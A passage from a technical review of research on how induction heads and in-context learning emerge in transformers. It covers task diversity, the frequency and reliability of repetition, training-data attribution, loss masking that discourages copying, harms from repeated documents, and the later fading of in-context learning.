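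Further progress requires β to grow. While α and β are zero, the gradient on β is about 0.006γ, so β cannot start growing until γ has. The gradient on α is proportional to β, so α starts growing after β. In the formula, γ acts through one exponential, β through an exponential inside that one, and α through a third inside both. Once all three are growing, they therefore speed one another up and the loss drops steeply. Muşat and colleagues later proved that their model learns in this order, with the output first and the previous-token head last.

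The formula also predicts that the first gradient is zero when L = N, because every label then appears in every context and guessing among the context labels gains nothing. In an experiment with the idealised head, eight labels and eight pairs, only two of six runs learned the in-context solution. The other four improved slowly and settled on a worse one. The full network also learned the in-context solution reliably only when there were more labels than pairs.

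Some variety of labels therefore helps the induction head start to form, but Singh and colleagues found that adding labels slowed copying. The findings are compatible because the formula uses one number for all the labels, so it leaves out the training needed to learn to output each one. A few labels beyond those in the context may be necessary, while many more may only add to what the model has to learn.

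### Recognising a known task or inferring a new one

The same kind of competition occurs when a model can store whole tasks. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Before training, they randomly drew a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with its own 10-by-10 table of transition probabilities. Each 512-token training sequence came from one of these chains, with no label to show which one.

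The trained models behaved like mixtures of four algorithms. Two of them retrieve a stored chain that fits the context, and two infer the probabilities from the context alone. Each type can use either the frequencies of single states or those of pairs. As an example, take three states and the context

a b a b a c a b a

Suppose the training set had only two chains, P and Q, equally common. In both, b and c always lead back to a. From a, chain P goes to b with probability 0.8 and to c with probability 0.2, and chain Q has these probabilities reversed.

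| Algorithm | How it predicts the next state | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state inference | By how often each state occurs in the context | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 |
| Pair inference | By what has followed the current state in the context | (3 + 1)/(4 + 3) ≈ 0.57 |
| Single-state retrieval | From the stored chains, weighted by how well their long-run state frequencies fit the context | 0.76 |
| Pair retrieval | From the stored chains, weighted by how well their transitions fit the context | 0.76 |

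Pair inference is essentially what an induction head does when the current token has occurred several times. The added 1 and 3 keep unseen transitions from having zero probability. The two retrieval algorithms agree here because each makes chain P 16 times as likely as Q.

Retrieval is best when the sequence comes from a stored chain. But suppose it comes from a new chain in which a leads to b with probability 0.6. As the context grows, the estimate from pair inference approaches 0.6, while retrieval assigns an increasingly high probability to chain P and keeps predicting 0.8. In the experiments, retrieval also became less accurate on new chains with longer contexts.

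Park and colleagues identified the algorithms with two tests. First, they shuffled the context, which disrupts any algorithm that uses pairs of states but leaves single-state frequencies unchanged. Second, they checked for retrieval by testing whether a model's predictions on a new chain were closer to the training chains than to another random set of the same size. They also fitted a weighted average of the four algorithms to each model's predictions, which it matched almost exactly.

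The models used retrieval when trained on few chains and inference when trained on many. After 839 training steps, predictions on new chains improved abruptly when the number of training chains reached about 64. Above that number, the models did almost as well on new chains as on familiar ones.

Training time mainly affected whether a model used single states or pairs. With 128 chains, pair inference appeared suddenly after about 600 steps. In a run with 64 chains, the attention patterns at this stage were those of a previous-token head and an induction head. However, a longer run drifted back towards retrieval.

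With 32 chains and enough training, a model relied on pair retrieval when the context at test time was short and on single-state inference when it was long. Its error on new chains therefore first rose and then fell as the context grew.

In an appendix, Park and colleagues write that the number of chains has almost no effect on the formation of induction heads. This seems to conflict with their main result, that pair inference dominates only with enough chains. Most likely, the number of chains barely affects when a model starts to use pairs, but does affect whether it uses them to infer a new chain or recognise a stored one. If so, sensitivity to pairs in the context isn't enough to show that a model has an induction head.

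They also found traces of stored chains in the second layer's feed-forward weights. For each transition, they looked for the unit whose output came closest to the right probabilities. With 4 training chains, the average mismatch was 0.09 for chains from the training set and 0.17 for new ones, where 0 is a perfect match. With 2,048 chains, it was 0.17 and 0.18. This supports the view that models trained on few chains recall their transition tables from the weights, although the analysis is correlational.

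The number of chains needed for pair inference to appear depends on the model's size and the number of states in each chain. A model four times as wide as the original needed 1,024 chains, 16 times as many, probably because a larger model can store more. With two states instead of ten, pair inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain, so it is much easier to store. Replacing rotary position encodings with learned absolute ones also delayed pair inference considerably, which fits the earlier evidence that absolute encodings support previous-token heads poorly.

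Park and colleagues compare their threshold with one that Raventós and colleagues (2023) found for linear regression. In that task, the model sees input-output pairs from an unknown linear function and has to predict the output for a new input. With few training functions, the model averages over those it has stored. Above a threshold number of functions, it can also estimate new ones. This is evidence that variety of tasks discourages recall more generally, but it does not concern induction heads, because the model has to compute the answer and cannot copy it from the context.

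### Abstract rules and symbol abstraction heads

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied a task in which it doesn't help to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The first three tokens follow the pattern ABA or ABB. The next two start a second sequence, which the model has to complete with the same pattern. For example, the answer is "map" after "cat dog dog sun map" and "sun" after "cat dog cat sun map". Each prompt uses four different tokens, and in the basic task any token can fill any role.

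An induction head cannot solve this because the last token, "map", has no earlier occurrence to match. The trained transformers instead formed symbol abstraction heads, which Yang and colleagues (2025) had first identified in large language models. Such a head attends from the third token to its earlier copy, and its output encodes which role has repeated. The output for "cat dog dog" is therefore similar to that for "red box box", although the two share no tokens. An induction head, by contrast, passes on the identity of a particular token.

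According to Li and Webb, the circuit in large language models continues with symbolic induction heads, which apply the same kind of pattern-matching to roles, and retrieval heads, which turn roles back into tokens. Their own models developed neither type of head and instead applied the rule by rotating the vector at the final position so that the output layer would read either the first or the second token of the new pattern. The study is therefore evidence about how models come to represent an abstract rule, but only indirect evidence about induction.

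To test whether a model used such a representation, Li and Webb changed the rule inside the network without changing any tokens. They averaged the vectors at the third token separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages should contain the rule and little else. At every layer, they added this difference to the vectors for a new ABA prompt, or subtracted it from those for a new ABB prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gave the answer for the other rule. A high flip rate means a single direction, independent of the tokens, controls which rule the model applies.

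They varied the data in four ways, using a transformer of the size of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers.

| What varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples, from 200 to 200,000 | Flip rate near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role, from 100% to 0% | Near 0% with all tokens restricted | 98% with none restricted |
| Vocabulary, from 50 to 10,000 tokens | 0% with 50 tokens and 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
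| Number of rules, 2 or 10, with a vocabulary of 100 | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |

The result for the number of examples provides little evidence about which mechanism a model learns. Models trained on few examples fitted their training data but failed on new prompts, so they had learned no general method.

Restricting tokens to one role gives a more informative test, because accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near its maximum. If "dog" only ever fills role B in training, a model can store that fact and recognise ABB without comparing any tokens. Li and Webb checked for this by swapping the roles at test time. The models failed on the swapped prompts when the vocabulary was 100 and every token was restricted, but with a large enough vocabulary they succeeded at every level of restriction. This is presumably because storing thousands of roles takes longer than learning to compare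 tokens, which resembles the race in Reddy's account.

The effect of vocabulary may have a similar cause. With 50 tokens there are 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 three-token examples, so each occurs about 400 times in 2 million training prompts. A model could store which rule goes with each example. With 500 tokens there are 499,000 examples, and each occurs only about four times. This explanation is a guess, because Li and Webb say only that the early solution at small vocabularies is based on simple token statistics.

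Models with small vocabularies eventually developed a high flip rate, but long after they had become accurate. With 50 tokens, this took the 12-layer model about 6.5 times as long as reaching 95% accuracy. A two-layer model with about half a million weights already had a flip rate of 96% by the time it became accurate. Spare capacity seems to make the shortcut easier to learn, as it did for the wider models that Park and colleagues trained.

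The two sets of rules in the last comparison differed in length as well as number. The ten rules were five-token patterns such as ABCBA, while the two rules were three tokens long. Longer patterns allow many more different examples, so the higher flip rate could come from the variety of examples as much as from the number of rules.

Li and Webb conclude that diversity of data, not architecture, is the main cause of these mechanisms. Even a plain feed-forward network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%, though it needed about 40,000 steps to learn the task and the transformer needed 20,000. The recurrent networks failed on the image task, but differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. In the abstract task with a vocabulary of 10,000, recall is hardly possible, and every prompt has the same layout.

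That fixed layout allows a positional shortcut. The example always fills positions 1 to 3 and the answer is always at position 4 or 5, so a model can compare tokens at fixed places, copy from a fixed place and still score 100% on every test in the study. The feed-forward network has separate weights for each position, so its design wouldn't carry the rule over to new positions. Varied tokens produced a rule that works for new tokens, but these experiments can't show whether it works at other positions.

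A second task in the study is much closer to ordinary induction. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall", which an induction head would give. Li and Webb found that the models marked which pair contained the queried name and then fetched the attribute from that pair. They call this mark a binding identifier, but here it matches the pair's place in the sequence. The mechanism resembles the second kind of induction head Elhage and colleagues mention, which fetches the position of the earlier match and then reads the next token.

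Diversity had a similar effect on this mechanism. When an intervention switched the identifier, the flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of 5 and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when every token appeared only as a name or only as an attribute.

### Why more classes help and more triggers hurt

These results seem to conflict with those of Kawata and colleagues, who found that extra trigger tokens make it harder to learn a rule that works at new positions. However, a different shortcut competes with the induction head in each task.

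In the image task and Reddy's version of it, each class keeps the same label throughout training, so a model can memorise the labels, but each additional class makes this slower to learn. In the copying task, the token after the trigger is drawn at random for each sequence. In the small experiment with 16 tokens, two of them triggers, a memorised answer would be right only one time in 14. Since there is no useful association to memorise, adding triggers cannot weaken recall any further. The shortcut that works in this task is to read the halfway position, regardless of which tokens appear.

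| | Classes in Reddy's task | Triggers in the copying task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for each class or trigger | Mostly the same in every sequence | A new random token in every sequence |
| Competing shortcut | Recall from the weights | Reading the halfway position |
| Effect of more types on the shortcut | Slower to learn | None |
| Effect of more types on the induction head | None in the idealised version | A weaker signal for each trigger |

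The last row depends on how each model represents tokens. In Reddy's idealised head, one number sets the strength of matching for every class, so all sequences train the same number. In the model of Kawata and colleagues, each trigger has its own entry, which leads to the 1/n threshold. A real transformer is probably between the two, since similar tokens can share directions in its learned embeddings. Singh and colleagues found that additional classes did slow matching in a trained network.

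The tests also differ. The copying task uses the same triggers as in training but at new positions, while the in-context tests use new classes. More triggers could make the first test harder and still help with the second. Bietti and colleagues saw signs of this benefit, since their induction head responded to every repeated token only when the triggers varied during training.

Adding classes could therefore have opposite effects when the data allow both shortcuts. It would make recall harder, but it might also slow down matching and give the model more time to learn a positional rule. These experiments do not test that case, because the matching item in Reddy's task can be in any of eight places, which rules out a simple positional rule, and the copying task has nothing to memorise.

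## How much repetition does an induction head need, and when does repetition do harm?

An induction head needs tokens that recur within a single context and are followed often enough by the same token as before. In one set of experiments, heads formed when one token in ten was a repeat and at least 30% of the repeats were followed by the same token as before. But when a small share of the training documents appears about a hundred times over the course of training, a language model can memorise them and become worse at copying from its context.

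### Frequency and reliability

The bursty sequences in the image-labelling task repeated both a class and its label, so they could not show how much each kind of repetition matters. Aoyama and colleagues separate two quantities:

- Frequency, f, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context.
- Reliability, r, is the share of those repeats that have the same follower as an earlier occurrence.

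In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", the last four tokens are repeats, so f is 4/10. The second A is followed by B again, and the second E is followed by F again. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F, so r is 2/4.

Both quantities rise with context length and differ a good deal between datasets. The averages below use GPT-2's tokenizer. CC-100 and FineWeb consist of web pages, while Dolma and the Pile mix several kinds of text.

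| Dataset | f, 64 tokens | r, 64 tokens | f, 1,024 tokens | r, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

To find out what frequency (f) and reliability (r) of repetition an induction head needs, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on generated text, one for each combination of ten frequencies (0.01 to 0.9) and six reliabilities (0.1 to 0.9). They generated sequences of 64 tokens based on how often each token follows each other token in web text. The first half of each sequence had no repeats, and the second half had the chosen frequency and reliability.

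Induction heads formed at a repeat frequency (f) of 0.1 whenever the reliability (r) was 0.3 or more. They never formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when 90% of the tokens were repeats. The total number of repeated pairs is therefore a poor predictor of whether heads form. Text with f = 0.1 and r = 0.9 has as many repeated pairs as text with f = 0.9 and r = 0.1 (f·r = 0.09 in both), but only the text with reliable repeats produced induction heads.

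A rough calculation shows why reliable repeats are worth more. Suppose a model would normally give the earlier follower a probability of p, and that matching tokens lets it change this to the correct value, r. Its average loss on the token after a repeat then falls by

r·log(r/p) + (1 − r)·log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

If p is 1/74, which is about average for text with the entropy of these sequences (6.2 bits per token), the loss falls by 3.55 nats per repeat when r is 0.9, but by only 0.12 when r is 0.1. Multiplying by the frequency of repeats gives 0.36 nats per token for the reliable text and 0.11 for the unreliable text.

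This is only part of the explanation, since heads also formed at f = 0.1 and r = 0.3, where the same calculation gives just 0.07. When 90% of tokens are repeats, a model can already improve its predictions a lot by giving every token in the context a higher probability, so an induction head probably adds less.

### The fitted boundary

Aoyama and colleagues summarised the 60 results in a formula for the highest prefix-matching score among a model's heads:

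score = σ(4.299 · (0.472·log f + 1.251·log r + 2.322)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The fitted boundary is the curve r = 0.156·f^(−0.378), where the score is 0.5. On this curve, the reliability r is 0.89 at a frequency of f = 0.01, 0.37 at f = 0.1 and 0.16 at f = 0.9. Because reliability has the larger coefficient, halving it means frequency must be about six times higher to keep the same score. The score changes gradually across the boundary. At f = 0.1 and r = 0.3, a little below the curve, the formula still gives 0.24.

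The boundary does not apply directly to real text. Models trained on CC-100 with 64-token contexts formed induction heads even though the average reliability was only 0.07. At CC-100's frequency of 0.17, the formula requires a reliability of 0.30. Doubling the frequency, to allow for the half of each artificial sequence that had no repeats, lowers the required reliability only to 0.23.

A likely reason is that the generator used the same frequency and reliability for all tokens. In real text, the first half of a surname probably has a much more reliable follower than "the" does, and a minority of reliable repeats may be enough to train a head. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much words differ in the reliability of their followers.

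They also varied repetition in real text by choosing which chunks to train on. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Larger shares made the heads stronger and their scores rise faster, but there was no statistically clear change in when the rise began. The comparison had only a few runs, so it could have missed a moderate shift.

### Word categories and skewed frequencies

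Real text has other regularities that could help induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues tested three of them with nine artificial distributions. The overall token frequencies were uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian, and each shape came in three versions:

- Each token affects which token comes next, and tokens belong to categories whose members tend to have similar followers.
- Each token affects the next, but there are no categories.
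- Each token is independent of the one before it.

They then imposed three levels of repetition on each distribution. By the prefix-matching score, the results were as follows.

| Frequency | Reliability | Where induction heads formed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Nowhere |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Only in the Zipfian distribution with categories |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | In all six distributions where each token affects the next |

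Skewed frequencies and categories therefore made a difference only when the amount of repetition was near the boundary. They could not produce an induction head when there was little repetition, and one formed without them when there was a lot. The evidence for their effect comes from only one distribution at one setting.

For models trained on independent tokens, the result depends on the measure. At the highest level of repetition, these models had low prefix-matching scores, but when a pair of tokens repeated, they predicted the second token well, and some of their heads strongly raised the correct logits. The context did contain something to learn, because imposing repeats on independent tokens makes them depend on one another. It is unclear why no head showed the usual attention pattern. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that heads that raise the correct logits without this pattern could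 reveal another mechanism for the same behaviour.

The independent tokens were also harder to predict, with an entropy of 9.5 to 13.3 bits compared with 6.2 to 6.5 bits for the other distributions. The experiment therefore does not separate the effects of local dependency and predictability.

### Predicting when the heads form

The amount of repetition affects how strong induction heads become, while the batch size and context size largely predict when they begin to form. The batch size, B, is the number of sequences in each update of the weights, and the context size, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, all trained on natural text:

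N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Here N is the number of training tokens before the prefix-matching score starts its steep rise. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.7 and 13.9, which gives 46 million tokens. Three runs with these settings averaged about 53 million. The number of parameters made no detectable difference.

The number of updates before induction heads form is N/(B·C), where N is the number of tokens, B is the batch size and C is the context size. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates by about 23% but increases the tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces the updates by 35% but increases the tokens by 30%. Small batches and short contexts therefore produce induction heads after fewer tokens, provided that the contexts still contain enough repeats. Heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

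A model that forms induction heads in fewer updates is not always better. With contexts of 1,024 tokens and a fixed training budget, the final loss fell as the batch size increased to 64, then rose at larger sizes even though the heads formed no later.

The finding that longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed to form induction heads seems to conflict with the analysis by Muşat and colleagues, in which formation time grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context. But in ordinary text, a longer context also provides more tokens per update and more repeats. Aoyama and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the difficulty of finding the right token among more candidates, at least at first. At their largest context sizes, heads appeared to form later again, so the formula may not hold for very long contexts.

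### Which training texts strengthen an induction head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample contributes to an induction head, whereas frequency and reliability describe a whole dataset. They used four models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. For each model, they scored every sample from the period when the heads formed, roughly a million in all.

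The score is an influence function, which estimates how a measurement of the model would change if one sample had slightly more weight in training:

influence(z) = −∇g(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the weights of one head, L(z, θ) is the loss on sample z, and g measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences. Training on z moves the weights roughly in the direction −H⁻¹∇L, where H describes the curvature of the loss, and ∇g shows how g changes as the weights move. If the head has only two weights and we leave out the curvature correction, then ∇g = (1, 0.5) and ∇L = (−0.2, 0.1) give an influence of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. This is positive, so training on the sample should strengthen the head.

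The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. They tended to be highly repetitive, and some were what Chen and colleagues call "garbage". They included program code, LaTeX, database records, XML files with long strings of encoded data that recur almost unchanged, and a text that consists of "Aczg" repeated.

Because influence scores are only estimates, Chen and colleagues also retrained the models with altered data. Ignoring the gradients from the most influential samples, usually about a tenth of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating these samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores with and without these changes, so the influential samples mainly control how fast the heads form.

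Repeated token pairs explain only part of the influence. In one control, the added text matched the selected samples in repeated token pairs and triples, entropy and subject area, but it strengthened the heads less. A version of the influence score that measured only where the head attends also chose less effective samples. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the model has to learn copying as well as matching.

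The sudden rise in induction scores did not coincide with any unusual data. Influential samples were spread evenly through that period, and samples from earlier or later steps worked just as well. The heads continued to grow when Chen and colleagues randomly masked 95% of the samples so that they had no effect on the weights.

That result is less surprising than it sounds, because a normal Pythia update uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The remaining 5% is still about 51 long sequences, most of which presumably contain many repeats. If the formula from Aoyama and colleagues applies here, cutting the batch to a twentieth of its size should only triple the number of updates a head needs.

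Chen and colleagues also generated new text of the influential kind by having a language model extract about 900 patterns from 2,000 influential samples and write programs to reproduce them. Adding this text raised the induction scores at the end of the period by 10–16% in the four models. With up to 50,000 added samples, the artificial text worked better than influential samples from the real data, but with 100,000 the real samples worked better. The researchers attribute the reversal to the limited number of patterns in the artificial text, which suggests that a large amount of repetitive data still benefits from variety.

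These causal tests only covered models with up to 160 million parameters. For OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers only inspected the influential samples. Many of these repeated a template or a table layout instead of an exact string, so heads in larger models may respond to a more abstract kind of repetition.

In the retrained Pythia models, the gain from context rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they acknowledge that the altered data could have affected both the heads and the gain through some other change in the model. The result's relevance to in-context learning also depends on what the gain from context measures.

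### Removing the training signal for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether other forms of in-context learning still develop when training does not encourage copying. Its method, HAPAX, leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already present in the context. In "the cat saw the cat sleep", HAPAX ignores the loss on the second "cat" because "the cat" has already occurred, but keeps the loss on "sleep" because "cat sleep" has not.

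This removes the benefit of copying and also makes training discourage it. An induction head would wrongly predict "saw" after the second "cat". Copying would also give the wrong prediction for every other token that still counts, because each one forms a pair that is new to the context. The reliability of the remaining repeats is therefore zero.

Şahin and colleagues trained a normal model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. HAPAX masked the loss on 31.7% of the tokens. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the correct token, compared with two in the normal model.

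A third model was trained with as many masked tokens as the HAPAX model, but at random positions. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Training on fewer tokens therefore does not by itself explain the HAPAX model's low accuracy.

The HAPAX model could still learn from examples in a prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested it on 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce itself, such as giving the capital of Egypt after examples with other countries. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the five examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues also tested prompts whose examples did not contain the correct answer.

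| Prompts | Normal model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer removed from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Part of the normal model's accuracy on standard prompts came from copying answers it had just seen. The difference was largest on three tasks with whole sentences, where the normal model scored 39.2% on standard prompts and the other model scored 9.4%. When the prompt lacked the correct answer, the normal model scored 4.7% and the other model 18.1%. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same time in training.

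A stricter version of HAPAX also masked near-copies, such as "National" with and without a space in front, which removed the loss on 52.5% of the tokens. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 89%. Accuracy on standard prompts was lower too, perhaps because the mask removed useful training signals. When the prompt didn't contain the correct answer, this model still did better than the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly.

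This kind of few-shot learning can therefore develop without strong copying or a sudden rise in induction heads. It may still depend on induction heads to some extent, because some weaker matching remained in the experiment. Previous-token heads may be useful for other purposes, such as combining the pieces of a word, and later heads can then use the information they provide. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into an untrained one, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though the later heads had not been trained.

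In the normal model, the gain from context rose suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that could not have been copied, the sudden rise disappeared, and the normal and HAPAX models were statistically indistinguishable. The link Chen and colleagues found between induction heads and the gain from context may therefore mostly reflect copying.

The main HAPAX results come from one run of each model, although two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Şahin and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Wang and Murfet, who sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter language model by changing the weight of selected tokens in the loss.

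### When the same documents recur

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of documents that recur across training in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the tokens appeared once, and the rest came from a small subset that appeared many times. If repeats made up 10% of training, for example, the subset could equal 1% of the total token count and be seen 10 times, or equal 0.01% and be seen 1,000 times.

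An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. An 800-million-parameter model trained on 10% repeated data did worst when it saw the repeated subset about 100 times. It then did little better on new text than a model less than half its size. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a large subset with few repeats is too hard to memorise, and that a tiny subset takes up little of the model's capacity. Between these extremes, they think the model can memorise the subset but uses much of its capacity to do so.

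They use a simple calculation to show why training might still favour it. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a model half that size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model gives up half its effective size to memorise the repeated 10% perfectly. Its average training loss is then

0.9 · 2.2 + 0.1 · 0 = 1.98

This is slightly less than 2.0, so memorising lowers the training loss even though the model gets worse at predicting new text.

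Repeated training data harmed copying more than general prediction. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times in a row. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, some models did as badly as models a third of their size trained without repeated data. On ordinary test text, the same amount of repetition did no more harm than shrinking the model by a factor of 1.15.

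The induction heads also became weaker. With 3% repeated data, the prefix-matching scores matched those of models about 1.5 times smaller on average, although another passage in the paper gives a factor of 2. The scores fell further than general performance only when repeats made up roughly 3–20% of the data.

In the worst cases with 50% repeated data, two-layer models stopped benefiting from additional copies of the paragraph. The damage also showed in single words. In "unDursleyish", a normal two-layer model gave the piece "ley" a probability of 68%, based on the earlier uses of "Dursley", while a model trained on repeated data gave it 0.4%.

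Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a simpler head, which recalls common combinations of tokens, replaced the induction head in one of their models. They looked for direct evidence that the induction head was less active or that other heads were interfering with it, but found no clear evidence of either.

Another possible explanation is that the models had less practice at copying, since memorised documents contribute little to the gradient. But the randomly masked model of Şahin and colleagues lost almost a third of its training signal and still copied normally, and the heads that Chen and colleagues studied grew with 95% of the samples masked, so losing 3% or 10% would probably do little harm. Competition for capacity is therefore more plausible, although Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how much capacity memorisation used.

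The number of repeats that causes harm depends on the size of the model. When repeated data made up 10% of the training data, 122 repeats had little effect on models below 100 million parameters but a large effect on models above that size. If the trend continues, just two repeats could harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hernandez and colleagues expected less damage in practice, because developers train such large models on more than the 100 billion tokens used in the experiment.

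### When repeated data speeds up learning

Repeating documents is not always harmful. When Chen and colleagues gave their models extra copies of influential texts, the induction heads formed sooner, with no noticeable effect on general language modelling or recall of facts. These texts had a lot of internal repetition, and the models saw the extra copies only briefly, far short of the hundred or more repeats that caused the worst damage in the 2022 experiments.

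Zucchet and colleagues (2025) report a more general benefit of repetition in their study of sparse attention, where a head, such as an induction head, puts most of its attention on a few positions. According to Şahin and colleagues, the study found that repetition in the training data speeds up the emergence of new behaviour. Aoyama and colleagues say that it used a synthetic associative-recall task, in which a model has to retrieve the item that goes with a given cue.

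This is compatible with the 2022 result because Zucchet and colleagues studied how soon the attention pattern appears, whereas Hernandez and colleagues measured how well a model predicted and copied text at the end of a long training run. Repetition could help a head form early and still damage copying later, once the model starts to memorise.

The tasks also differ. Associative recall consists entirely of finding the right item, so extra training on the same material can strengthen the attention pattern this requires. Ordinary documents contain many details that a model can predict only by memorising them, and this memorisation can take capacity away from copying.

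### Repetition and position

None of these language-model experiments tests for positional shortcuts. They vary how often tokens or documents recur, but not whether the right token is always at a fixed place or distance. This matters because in text that repeats one short string, such as the influential "garbage" samples, copying from a fixed number of tokens back works as well as an induction head.

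The heads that Chen and colleagues studied probably match tokens, because the random blocks in the scoring test varied in length from 8 to 20 tokens. The test doesn't show whether the rest of the model used a shortcut, or whether less varied distances in training would have produced one. A direct test would hold frequency and reliability constant, change only the spread of distances between repeats, and measure copying at distances that did not occur in training.

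## Can the learned mechanism change with more training or different data?

A transformer can replace the mechanism it learned first, even when that mechanism already gives the right answer on all its training data. In experiments with labelled images, in-context learning appeared and then faded over long training. In experiments with English grammar, some models never settled on one rule. Changing the training data can also change which mechanism forms, even if the new data are consistent with both mechanisms. Nobody seems to have tested whether a positional shortcut would survive much longer training or a later change of data.

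### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped most of their image-labelling experiments after about 500,000 training steps, when in-context learning was still improving. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended training in the same setting to up to 50 million steps. The models' accuracy at copying labels from the context peaked and then fell, while their ability to recall labels from the weights slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the decline in copying.

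Chan and colleagues had seen such a decline only when some sequences had no matching image in the context. In the longer runs, every context had matching images, so copying alone could have solved the task.

More varied content delayed the fading of in-context learning but did not prevent it. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 classes of 20 images than with 1,600 classes of 160, though both datasets had 256,000 images. A Zipfian distribution of classes with an exponent of 1 also delayed the peak and slowed the decline, but with an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. When the researchers replaced the images with token embeddings from a language model, in-context learning faded sooner, probably because that dataset was smaller.

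The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. A moderate penalty stopped the decline for as long as the runs lasted, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than recall. Too strong a penalty brought the decline back. Penalising only the attention layers did not help, but penalising the feed-forward layers or the network that processes the images did. Other research indicates that feed-forward layers store learned associations, so the penalty probably worked by limiting recall.

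Singh and colleagues did not test language models, and they trained only two models per setting. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the gain from context stayed roughly level after its sudden rise. The large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural text might only delay the fading past the point where training usually ends.

### The strategy that takes over

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a model small enough to inspect, with two attention layers of eight heads each. The model learned 12,800 image classes with fixed labels. Each sequence contained two labelled images followed by a query image from one of their two classes.

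A mixture of recall and in-context learning replaced copying. The paper calls this mixture context-constrained in-weights learning. The model used its weights to recognise which of the two labels in the context belonged to the query image, but it could not produce a label that was missing from the context. "Constrained recall" is a shorter name for this.

Suppose that in training, class A always has label 7, B has label 9 and C has label 4. The researchers could tell the strategies apart with sequences like these, where the query is always an image of A:

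| Context | Answer by copying | Answer by constrained recall | Answer by ordinary recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 1 | 0 | A guess | 7 |
| A 9, B 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| B 7, C 4 | A guess | 7 | 7 |
| B 9, C 4 | A guess | A guess | 7 |

On sequences like the one in the second row, the model first answered by copying and later by recall. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. By the end, the model chose the right label on 98.7% of sequences like the one in the third row, where guessing would score 50%. It did barely better than chance on sequences like the one in the fourth row, so it had learned almost no ordinary recall.

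Most of the change happened in the first layer. Its heads initially attended to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction circuit, but later attended to the current token, so each label carried information only about itself. The second-layer heads kept matching the query against the labels and copying the best match.

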